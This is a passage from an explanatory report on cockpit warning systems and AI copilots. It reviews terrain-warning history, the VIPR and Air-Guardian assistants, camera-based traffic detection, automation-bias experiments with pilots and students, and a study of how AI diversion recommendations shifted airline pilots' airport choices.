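The 70% figure is a poor standard for cockpit warnings, though. "Reliability" here means the share of all judgements that are correct, which depends heavily on how common threats are. The system in the base-rate example is 99% reliable, yet 91% of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable in the same conditions, because only one check in 1,000 involves a real threat. The 70% rule is more useful in laboratory tasks like the one with the gauge, where problems are frequent. For rare threats, a buyer needs to know the detection rate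 and the number of false alarms per flight hour.

Even a good detector may help less than its accuracy suggests. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged whether a signal was present with the help of an aid that had a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and displayed the certainty of its judgments. Together, person and aid performed close to the worst level that the researchers' models predicted, and well below pairs of people. The participants gave the aid too little weight. This was a simple laboratory task, but the result is a reason to test the pilot and the warning system together instead of adding up their separate scores.

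### Ground-proximity warning

In the 1960s and 1970s, airliners that were working properly kept flying into the ground because their crews didn't realise it was there. The industry calls this controlled flight into terrain. Don Bateman, a Canadian engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell, connected a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, to recorded warnings such as "Terrain" and "Pull up". The warnings sounded in sequence as the aircraft came closer to the ground (Aviation Today, 2006). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the system compulsory on transport aircraft in the 1970s.

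The first version had two serious weaknesses. It sensed only the ground directly below, so it was reasonably good at warning of gradually rising ground but poor at warning of a cliff. An aircraft flying at 250 knots reaches a ridge two nautical miles ahead in about 29 seconds, and if the land in between is flat, the altimeter cannot detect the ridge in advance. The other weakness was false alarms. According to AOPA, the US association of private pilots, crews tended to ignore the system's warnings or lose time deciding whether they were real.

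In 1995 a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The crew had selected the wrong radio beacon from the flight management system, which listed two with the same name, and the aircraft turned towards high ground. Its older type of ground proximity warning system sounded only seconds before impact.

An enhanced system came into use in 1996, and the industry now calls this kind of equipment a terrain awareness and warning system. According to the pilots' magazine Flying, it compares the aircraft's altitude and its GPS position, speed and direction with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. The system can therefore warn about a ridge that the aircraft hasn't reached yet. It can also distinguish a descent towards a runway from a descent towards a hillside, which the first version often could not. Better information reduced both misses and false alarms, which moving the threshold could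 not have done.

Years after the first system entered service, AOPA called this type of accident the largest single category for commercial jets worldwide. According to Flying magazine, the newer equipment helped end its place as the leading cause of fatal crashes at US airlines. The equipment was not the only cause of the improvement. In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, set up an international task force of more than 150 representatives from across the industry to halve these accidents in five years. Radar coverage and crew training also improved in the same decades, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the equipment from the other causes. This is still much stronger evidence than there is for any AI copilot.

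The improved system still gives unwanted alarms. According to the US National Business Aviation Association, pilots have reported terrain alerts on an extended visual approach to Henderson Executive Airport near Las Vegas. Helicopters are a harder case because they often fly low on purpose. After a night helicopter crash in the Gulf of Mexico killed all ten people on board, US accident investigators recommended terrain warning systems for turbine helicopters with six or more passenger seats. A report hosted by SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, describes a concern that false or nuisance alarms would reduce the equipment's benefit.

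Unlike a false alarm, a nuisance alarm warns of a real hazard, such as a hill that the pilot can see and already plans to turn away from. Better maps can't prevent this kind of alarm, because they don't show what the pilot has noticed.

### VIPR: estimating what the pilot knows

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a US defence research centre, has built an assistant for fighter pilots called VIPR (Virtual Intelligent Peer-Reasoning agent), which tries to supply this missing information. APL's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* explains that VIPR tracks the enemy and estimates, from second to second, what the pilot intends and understands. John Winder, who co-leads the project, says that fighter pilots' confidence can turn into a kind of tunnel vision.

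VIPR estimates the pilot's state of mind with a *recurrent conditional variational autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. To do this well, it has to keep the most important information. "Variational" means the network uses a range of likely values instead of a single one. "Recurrent" means it carries information forward over time, and "conditional" means its output depends on the current situation. In VIPR, the compressed numbers represent the pilot's probable observations, beliefs and decisions.

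A second network treats the aircraft in the fight as points joined by lines and predicts where the enemy aircraft will go. VIPR can then compare the dangers in the fight with those the pilot seems to know about, and it gives a warning if the pilot has missed something critical. It can also go well beyond advice by flying the aircraft itself to save the pilot's life, or by controlling other aircraft in the group while the pilot sets their objectives.

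Inferring what someone knows from what they do is difficult. Suppose a pilot is chasing one aircraft when another fires a missile from the right. If the pilot breaks away, they almost certainly noticed. If they keep chasing, they may have missed the missile, or they may have decided that there is time for one more shot. For several seconds the two cases look much the same. An AI that warns on weak evidence that the pilot has missed a threat will interrupt pilots who already know about it, but waiting for stronger evidence uses up the seconds in which a warning would help. The Army's helicopter associate of the 1990s had a similar problem when it prepared for a fight that its crew meant to avoid.

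APL's account doesn't give VIPR's threshold or how often it misjudges what the pilot knows. In June 2024, after three years of development, VIPR ran only in simulation, and the team was still preparing to evaluate it formally with pilots. Early reactions were anecdotal. Winder said that former pilots on the team enjoyed the simulation, and that he, as a non-pilot, survived for "maybe eight seconds" alone but could win with VIPR. That is weak evidence of threat detection, because VIPR can also fly, and a beginner might do better simply because the software does most of the flying. In combat, the software must also tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones, which is a separate source of error.

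### Air-Guardian: comparing where pilot and network look

Researchers at MIT tried to find out more directly what a pilot has missed by tracking the pilot's eyes. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes their system, Air-Guardian. It contains a neural network that learned to fly by copying two hours of expert flights through a simulated canyon. The network receives the same images as the pilot and computes its own control commands. An algorithm called VisualBackProp then traces those commands back through the network to estimate how much each pixel contributed to them. The result is a *saliency map*, which is brightest where the image influenced the network most.

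Air-Guardian reduces the map to a single point by averaging the positions of the pixels, weighted by their brightness. It does the same for the pilot's gaze. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the network's map has a weight of 1 at pixel 100 and a weight of 3 at pixel 200. The centre is (1 × 100 + 3 × 200) / 4 = 175. If the pilot's gaze centres on pixel 150, the distance is 25. If it centres on pixel 60, the distance is 115. With a threshold of 80, the pilot keeps control in the first case and the guardian takes over in the second. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text describes this rule.)

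The mathematics also allows the pilot and the guardian to share control. The shared command is the one that differs least from their two commands, with a weight on each difference. If the pilot commands a bank of 10 degrees left with a weight of 1, and the guardian commands 20 degrees right with a weight of 9, the shared command is 17 degrees right. In the simulator experiment, however, either the pilot or the guardian had full control at any given time.

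Six people with no training for the task flew the simulated canyon with a joystick, ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot. The collision rate was 46% without the guardian and 23% with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). The average score rose from 0.31 to 0.49 with the guardian. Each waypoint was worth 0.5 points, so people still reached no more than about one per flight.

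These results show that the guardian helped beginners in a game, but not that it catches threats a trained pilot would miss. The guardian flew better than these players, so handing it control at random moments might also have reduced collisions. A third condition with random handovers would have shown how much the gaze comparison contributed. Yin and colleagues don't report the order of the rounds, so practice could explain some of the difference.

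The same team tested the idea on a real drone. Six people each flew it towards a red camping chair eight times with the guardian and eight times without. With the guardian, the greatest distance from the straight path fell on average from 1.03 to 0.86, and the top speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10. The researchers interpret both reductions as lower risk, but acknowledge that the task was easy. In this main drone test, they estimated the pilot's attention with a network that imitated one pilot's flying. The supplementary material covers the field trials with an eye tracker.

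The method has some limits that a larger trial wouldn't remove. If two hazards are equally bright on the map, one on the left and one on the right, their average lies in the middle, where there may be nothing. A pilot who looks straight at either hazard could seem distracted. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose map tends to highlight the goal, and they say other networks would need more than one measure. Pilots in real cockpits also move their eyes constantly between the instruments and the view outside, so looking away from the spot the map highlights is often correct. People can also look at something without noticing it. When the gaze matches the map, Air-Guardian doesn't check the pilot's commands, so, according to the paper, it can't fully guarantee safety.

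Taking control also creates a new problem, because the pilot has to know that the AI has done so. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* mentions feedback that an indicator such as a bar might make this clearer. Press coverage tends to be less careful about the evidence. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* quotes a Forbes article from June 2026 that calls Air-Guardian "a model for how the virtual co-pilot relationship should work", but tests with six people are too few to support that conclusion.

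The more conventional approach monitors the aircraft instead of the pilot's attention. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of software on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The software blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safe limits. This works whether the pilot is distracted, mistaken or unconscious. Yin and colleagues argue that comparing attention could reveal a problem much earlier, before the aircraft nears a limit. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much earlier.

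Software can also use gaze tracking to give hints while leaving the person in control. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), people acting as military mission commanders supervised drones from a simulated command centre. Software tracked their eyes and guided their attention with visual cues. They performed better with the cues, although 88% of them didn't notice any. Such cues avoid the annoyance of an alarm, and this is probably the most encouraging of the gaze results. But most participants couldn't have judged whether a cue was right, and a wrong one might steer a pilot's eyes away from a threat without the pilot noticing.

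### Cameras that look for other aircraft

The collision-avoidance system on airliners detects other aircraft by their transponders, and crews must normally follow its commands. EASA explains that the system's cost and weight have kept it out of the smaller aircraft that private pilots mostly fly. These pilots have traditionally relied on looking out of the window in uncontrolled airspace.

Daedalean, a Swiss company, wants to add cameras to aircraft, along with a neural network that searches the images for other aircraft. It developed PilotEye, the version for aeroplanes, with the US avionics manufacturer Avidyne. Ailumina Vista is the version for helicopters. The main advantage over a transponder-based system is that cameras can detect drones, gliders, birds and aircraft without a working transponder. The system points out traffic and the pilot decides what to do, so it fits the definition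 of an AI copilot better than Air-Guardian does.

The published performance figures are the developer's own. SourceHere repeats that Ailumina Vista can track up to 36 moving objects at once and has had more than 1,200 hours of flight testing. It also says that the same image always produces the same output, which makes the system easier to test, but a network can give the same wrong answer every time. Daedalean's *Visual traffic detection* claims that the technology is "more attentive and reliable than human vision". The claim about attentiveness is easy to believe because a camera doesn't get tired. To support the claim about reliability, the company would need to compare the system with pilots on the same encounters, including hazy skies and low sun, and report misses and false alarms for both. No independent comparison like this appears to be public.

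There is some evidence that the system works in ordinary flying conditions. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told Alex Scerri of the helicopter magazine Vertical that a Bell OH-58 helicopter had used it on a 70-nautical-mile test circuit. The flight mainly tested a separate system that navigates by terrain without satellite signals, so it is weak evidence about detection.

Certification has taken longer than the company expected. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, as Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reports. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025 as the expected date. By June 2025, AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported that regulators had completed two of four audits and that approval should come by the end of the year. In October 2025, AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been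 certified for civil aviation. No approval seems to have followed.

The delay doesn't necessarily mean the detector is bad. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators normally trace each function of a program back to a written requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so they also have to examine the training data and find out how the network behaves in conditions the data didn't cover. Daedalean is applying for the middle of aviation's five software assurance levels, which is for software whose failure would be serious but not catastrophic. That level makes sense only if pilots keep looking out of the window, because a missed glider becomes more dangerous if they come to rely on the cameras.

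Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation, and that developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne in September 2026. For traffic detection, the most useful requirement would be a trial in which pilots fly with and without the cameras, on routes that include aircraft the system is known to miss.

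## What did pilots do when earlier decision aids were wrong?

Pilots often followed the wrong advice. In the best-known simulator experiments, most or all of them shut down an engine because an automated checklist or message pointed to it, although other instruments in front of them indicated otherwise. But in a less well-known experiment, students did better overall with an aid that failed on about one event in eight than with no aid.

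These aids were much simpler than an AI copilot. They followed fixed rules, such as showing a message when a sensor reading passes a limit, and in several experiments the researchers scripted the wrong output in advance. The findings therefore show how people respond when a machine that is usually right is wrong, but not how often an AI copilot will be wrong.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

Around 1990, NASA researchers tested checklists on cockpit screens. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe two designs. In one, the crew had to acknowledge each item as they finished it. In the other, the system detected finished items and marked them itself. Twelve crews from a major airline took part in the simulator evaluation at NASA, and a paper checklist was included for comparison.

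*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined one decision, probably from the same simulation, in which crews had to choose which of two engines to shut down. The automated system identified one engine as badly damaged, but the ordinary gauges showed that the other was in worse condition. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75% of crews with the automated checklist shut down the engine it pointed to, compared with 25% of crews using paper. The crews with the automated checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

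These percentages probably come from very few people. If the twelve crews were spread evenly over the three checklists, three of four crews made the mistake with one checklist and one of four with another. If four of those eight crews would have made the mistake whichever checklist they used, randomly dividing the eight into two equal groups would still give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

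Pilots also shut down the wrong engine without any automated advice. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 misjudged which engine was causing smoke and vibration and shut down the wrong one before crashing near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. Judging the aid's effect therefore requires comparing crews with and without it, and four crews in each group are too few to measure the difference well.

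Six years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During the simulated flight, a message reported an engine fire, but none of the other signs of fire appeared. Aviation Today reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots of five such signs.

Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" of the pilots shut the engine down, while a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports that all of them did. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not shut down an engine because of such a message alone, and would instead reduce its power to idle. They broke their own rule, which is stronger evidence of a mistake than a researcher's opinion about what they should have done.

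When the pilots explained their decisions in interviews, they also tended to "remember" signs of fire that they would have expected but that had never appeared. This matters to investigators and designers, who often ask pilots what they checked, because a pilot can sincerely report having confirmed a warning when the instruments showed no sign of a problem.

The same flights contained less obvious failures, such as a cleared altitude that the system loaded wrongly. The pilots missed about 55% of these. That number is harder to interpret because no group flew without the automation, and pilots who set the altitude by hand also sometimes get it wrong and fail to notice.

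### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick filled that gap with an experiment published in 1999, although they tested students instead of pilots. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 of these events over eight trials, each a little longer than eight minutes.

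Half the students had an aid that announced events and displayed what to do. On six events it displayed nothing, and on another six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so it was clear which to follow when they conflicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce. Students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average implies 59%.) When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed 3.92 out of six on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

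Despite this, the aided group did better over the whole session, because the aid helped on the many events it got right.

| Events | Number of events | Correct, with aid | Correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's prompt was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid's prompt was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| **All events** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

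The unaided group received no prompts, so its column shows how the students handled the same events alone. The "about 6" is the total minus the other two rows.

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on events where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having if all mistakes are equally bad. If mistakes on the events where it failed are more than about 1.8 times as bad as the others, the students would have been better off without it. In a cockpit they could easily be that bad, since shutting down a healthy engine is worse than reporting a waypoint late.

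The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. At those rates, it stops being useful once it fails on about one event in five, which is 80% reliability. This rough break-even point is a little stricter than the 70% that Wickens and Dixon found when they pooled 20 studies. Real users would probably change their behaviour as failures became more common, so the true break-even point could be lower or higher.

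These students missed events and followed bad instructions, but not because they thought the aid was nearly perfect. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both.

### Poor routes and the wrong kind of ice

Many of the decisions that AI copilots would support are less clear-cut than whether an engine is on fire, and two other experiments are closer to them. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots use a computer tool to change their route in flight, usually because of the weather. Each pilot used one of three versions. In the simplest, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer calculated its consequences, such as the fuel it would use. In the second, the pilot could also set conditions, such as avoiding turbulence, and ask for a route that met them. The third proposed a route by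 itself as soon as there was a problem.

In some situations the tool proposed a poor route because it did not allow for uncertainty in the weather forecast. A route through a gap between two storms, for example, looks fine if the storms will be exactly where the forecast puts them. Although the pilots could see the storms on the same map, those who received an automatic proposal spent less time exploring other routes and were more likely to accept a poor one. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow how an early proposal affected what they considered next.

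That result usefully adds to the engine studies because here no gauge contradicted the tool. The pilots had to notice a weakness in its reasoning, which takes knowledge and effort. Accepting a mediocre route is also easier to defend than shutting down a healthy engine, and reasonable pilots can disagree about how risky a gap between storms is.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied in-flight icing, where a wrong diagnosis can be fatal because the remedies conflict. If ice on the wings causes a stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If ice on the tail causes the stall, the pilot generally has to pull back and retract the flaps. Pilots can recognize a wrong diagnosis mainly by how the aircraft and its controls feel, and they have only seconds to judge that.

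Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that identified the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were right. When the displays were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, particularly if the display gave instructions or if the pilots had not met that kind of icing before.

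This is one of the most informative of the pilot studies because it included an unaided group. Like the student experiment, it shows both the benefit and the harm of the aid in the same task, but with qualified pilots under time pressure. However, each group had only nine pilots, and the experiment was not designed to estimate how often a real icing system would be wrong.

### Why did people follow the aid?

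Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described automation bias as a mental shortcut, in which people use an automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Most such shortcuts work. A pilot who acts on a fire message without checking five other indicators saves time and is usually right.

Parasuraman and Manzey put more weight on attention. They argued that automation bias overlaps with *complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Psychologists had usually treated the two separately. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with monitoring the machine. Each time someone skips a check and the machine works correctly, checking seems less worthwhile.

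Their account also covers errors that a simple shortcut does not explain. A person may look at the right gauge and fail to take in what it shows because they are distracted or already expect a certain reading. This fits the false memories of the airline pilots, although those memories could also have formed afterwards, as the pilots tried to make sense of what they had done.

Skitka's team also considered shared responsibility. People often put in less effort when others are working on the same task. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Users may treat a machine as another member of the group. Among the students with the aid, those who said that it let them hand over responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). But the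 students answered these questions after the session, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

Some of the errors might not be errors of judgement. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that researchers can't call an operator complacent until they know how often an ideal operator would check. Someone with a joystick task and a dozen other things to watch shouldn't look constantly at a gauge that an alarm already covers. Even an ideal operator would therefore miss some events when the alarm fails, and the students' 41% miss rate could partly result from dividing their attention sensibly.

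This defence is weaker for the engine fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of fire messages are real, and that the five other indicators all show no fire in every false alarm but in only one real fire in 1,000. Out of 20,000 messages, 19,000 would be real and 1,000 false. The other indicators would all show no fire in 19 of the real fires and in all 1,000 false alarms. So when only the message appears, the chance of a fire is 19 in 1,019, or about 2%, even though 95% of all fire messages are real.

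Shutting down the engine could still make sense if ignoring a real fire were more than about 50 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. Some pilots might accept that ratio, particularly near an airport. But they could have reduced the engine to idle while they looked for other signs, as the pilots in the interviews said they would.

People may also have followed the false messages because they prefer acting to doing nothing. In these experiments, obeying a false message usually meant taking some action, while the gauges implied that nothing was wrong. People with that preference would follow such a message whether or not it came from a computer.

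### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Skitka used written scenarios to try to separate some of the reasons people follow a computer's bad advice. If they trust computers more than gauges, they should still follow the advice when the researcher gives them the gauge readings. If they don't check the gauges, the bias should disappear once they have the readings.

Seventy students imagined a twin-engine aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed the other one failing. They made 18 choices, each with a different stated reliability for the computer and the gauges and a different distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.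 Some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

Two more scenarios tested the preference for action. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated a shutdown was needed while the computer did not. Students followed the computer about 68% of the time when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges about 69% of the time when they indicated one. They had no overall preference for the computer. A scenario with 69 students about a possible engine fault in a car gave a similar result, but only when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood.

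Skitka concluded that people make these errors mainly because they don't look at the other information, and that they weigh it fairly once they have it. If so, that is encouraging, because it is easier to make people look at information than to change how they weigh it. But the students were reading scenarios, not flying. They had no time pressure or second task, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, which pilots almost never know. A later experiment also complicates the conclusion. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people followed wrong instructions partly because they failed to use other information and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better.

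Recording where pilots look as they decide would give better evidence. A pilot who never looks at the gauges before shutting down the engine has taken a shortcut or run out of attention. Removing the other tasks should help a pilot who was short of attention more than one who had got used to not checking. If pilots do look and still follow the message, researchers could ask them to report the reading immediately, before they can misremember it. A pilot who reports it correctly has weighed the evidence and chosen to follow the computer.

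To test whether pilots respond reasonably to an aid, researchers would need to vary how reliable it is and how serious its mistakes are. Pilots who are weighing the risks should check the aid more when it is less reliable or its mistakes are more serious. Researchers could also have a human colleague give the same wrong advice. If pilots follow the colleague just as often, automation bias has less to do with automation than the name suggests. None of the five experiments included that comparison.

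### A second person, accountability and training

Airline crews rely on two pilots checking each other. Skitka's team tested whether a second person helps by giving 144 students the same flying task, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the students missed 1.85 events and followed 3.25 wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

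The design probably made the second person less useful than the pilot monitoring in a real cockpit. The student in that role had to work through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a copilot's other duties, and only the other student could press the buttons. The pairs had also never worked together, whereas airline pilots train in calling out what they see. Skitka mentions a parallel experiment at NASA in which professional pilots flew in crews and still made these errors. No pilots flew alone in that experiment, so it can't show whether the second pilot prevented some of them.

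The same experiment tested three ways to get students to check the aid's instructions. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. This teaching did not reduce the number of events they missed.

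That pattern is plausible, because a forewarned person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when an alert is missing. But the students heard the explanation shortly before they started, and it's unclear how much of the benefit would last through six months of routine flying. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A reduction of about a third is consistent with that, since the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

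The results on accountability are mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some of their airline pilots feel accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this link only after they had the results, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In the 2000 experiment, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

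### Experience and workload

Experience offers only limited protection against these errors. The pilots who shut down the engine were airline professionals, and the crews in the 1992 study came from a major airline. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a 1998 study in which pilots with around 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups showed complacency. In a 2001 study, pilots noticed fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. In a 2005 simulation, an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft failed near the end, and far fewer experienced air traffic controllers spotted the conflict than when they worked without the aid.

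These studies cover different tasks and professions, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one laboratory. They also suggest why practice with a system isn't enough. Someone who uses a reliable aid for years mostly practises agreeing with it. Complacency falls sharply when an aid's reliability varies over time, presumably because people then have a reason to keep watching, but making a cockpit warning unreliable on purpose would be undesirable.

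Parasuraman and Manzey stress workload most, but the student experiments support this only loosely. The students always had to divide their attention because the joystick task ran throughout, so the experiment never tested them under a lighter workload. Those who found the task easy were more likely to follow wrong instructions, but they may have found it easy because they were relying on the aid.

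Students with the aid also rated the task about as difficult and effortful as students without it did. They were no better at tracking the target, though their tracking would probably have improved if the aid had freed up much attention. So the aided students were somewhat less vigilant, with no measurable reduction in workload.

### What carries over to AI copilots

People tend to check less when a machine is usually right. This tendency appeared with checklists, fire messages, route planners and icing displays, in both pilots and students. It should carry over, at least to some extent, to software built on machine learning, since there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't.

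The rates of 41% for missed events and 75% for crews don't carry over to other settings, because they come from particular tasks with failures that the researchers chose and that anyone who looked could easily detect. The aid in the student experiment failed on 12 events in about 67 minutes, far more often than a real warning system would, so this experiment, like Dixon's with the gauge, could understate the problem. It could also overstate it, because students in a laboratory, unlike pilots with passengers, have nothing to lose.

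An AI copilot also differs from earlier aids in ways these experiments did not test. The pilot can question it and challenge its answers, which could expose a bad recommendation or produce a convincing explanation for it. Its advice may combine weather, fuel, runway lengths and the state of the aircraft, so when it is wrong, there may be no single gauge that contradicts it.

Most of the early experiments did not test whether an aid could nudge pilots towards one of several acceptable options. Layton, Smith and McCoy came closest, but their tool did not account for uncertainty in forecasts. Zhang, Feger and colleagues have since tested this kind of influence on 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert (*Beyond Recommendations*, 2024).

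## Do an AI's recommendations change which option pilots choose?

An AI's recommendations probably do change which option pilots choose, although the best evidence comes from only 32 pilots. Zhang and colleagues gave them three simulated emergencies, one of which left the choice of airport open. In that emergency, seven of the eight pilots without AI help chose Berlin. None of the eight who received recommendations chose Berlin, and six chose Hanover. Hanover was the tool's first suggestion, but it was a poor one because the airport was filling up with other diverted flights.

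### Four versions of one tool

The tool ran on a tablet beside a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. Every version showed a map and a table of the surrounding airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each version:

- no AI help: the map and table appeared once the emergency began, with the nearest airports at the top
- recommendations: in the emergency, the software ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended
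- hints: the table was available throughout the flight, and the software highlighted possible problems in yellow or red but recommended nothing
- both: hints during normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency

The hints changed with the situation. A 16-knot crosswind might not be highlighted in normal flight but turn red after an engine failure, when landing in a crosswind is harder. The recommendations version also used yellow and red to mark criteria that an airport barely met or failed.

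The pilots worked for four German airlines. Each flew alone, thought aloud, and announced where they would divert, but did not have to fly there. All faced the same three emergencies in the same order.

### Two ordinary emergencies and a trap

In the first emergency, an engine failed soon after the aircraft left Geneva for London. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with long runways and easier terrain than Geneva. The researchers wanted pilots to agree with this advice and begin to trust the tool, since a real system would be right most of the time.

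In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Munich, and the tool recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four other pilots the researchers had consulted beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected many pilots to disagree with the tool.

The last scenario was designed so that the tool would give poor advice. About an hour before landing on a flight from Sharm El Sheikh, a power cut closed Hamburg for at least several hours. The tool recommended Hanover, which is the usual alternate for Hamburg and has good ground connections to it. But the tool had no information about traffic, so it could not account for the other aircraft bound for Hamburg, which also needed somewhere to land. The scenario was based on a real closure in which Hanover had filled up.

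The software scored each airport with a weighted sum of its marks on separate criteria. An airport lost more points for failing a criterion than it gained for exceeding it. A factor left out of the sum had no effect on the ranking, however important it was. In an invented example, an airport gains half a point for each criterion it meets, loses half a point for a slightly wet runway and loses two points if it has no room for more traffic. With four criteria that don't include traffic, Hanover meets all of them and scores 2, while Berlin has a slightly wet runway and scores 1. If the software also counted traffic, and Hanover was full but Berlin had room, Hanover would drop to 0 and Berlin would rise to 1.5.

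The consulted pilots had brought up the traffic at Hanover without prompting, and suggested Berlin, Dresden or Leipzig instead. To make Hanover more tempting, the researchers gave those airports slightly worse but workable weather. They also told all 32 pilots that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table. When a pilot mentioned traffic and still considered Hanover, the researchers said the airport was running out of room, as a controller would have. The pilots who chose Hanover were therefore the ones who hadn't considered traffic.

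### What the pilots chose

| Choice when Hamburg closed | No AI help | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Two of the pilots without AI help avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer and didn't mention traffic, so they avoided the problem partly by luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the software changed the pilots' choices than that it stopped them from thinking about traffic. Five pilots without help thought about traffic, compared with two who received recommendations, but chance could easily produce that gap in groups of eight.

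There was no such shift in the other two emergencies. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle after the engine failure, and 31 chose Casablanca for the sick passenger. Fourteen pilots said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger was in danger. The tool's advice did no visible harm in either case, but harm was unlikely because nearly all the pilots without AI help chose the same airports.

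### From the facts to a choice, or from a proposal back to reasons

Many airlines teach pilots to decide in a fixed order called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then, after a pause for thought, decision, execution and check. Zhang and colleagues call this *forward reasoning*, because the pilot starts with the situation and works towards an airport. A recommendation encourages *backward reasoning*, in which the pilot starts with a proposed airport and looks for reasons to accept or reject it.

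Reasoning forward and reasoning backward can both lead to a good decision, but they raise different questions. A pilot reasoning forward asks what matters when a big airport closes, and other aircraft are a fairly obvious answer. A pilot reasoning backward asks what is wrong with Hanover, and nothing on the tablet suggests a problem.

The pilots' spoken comments give some support to this account. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight with hints came up with their own options. In the medical emergency, most pilots who had both kinds of help used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. Pilots with only recommendations more often started from the proposal and then checked it.

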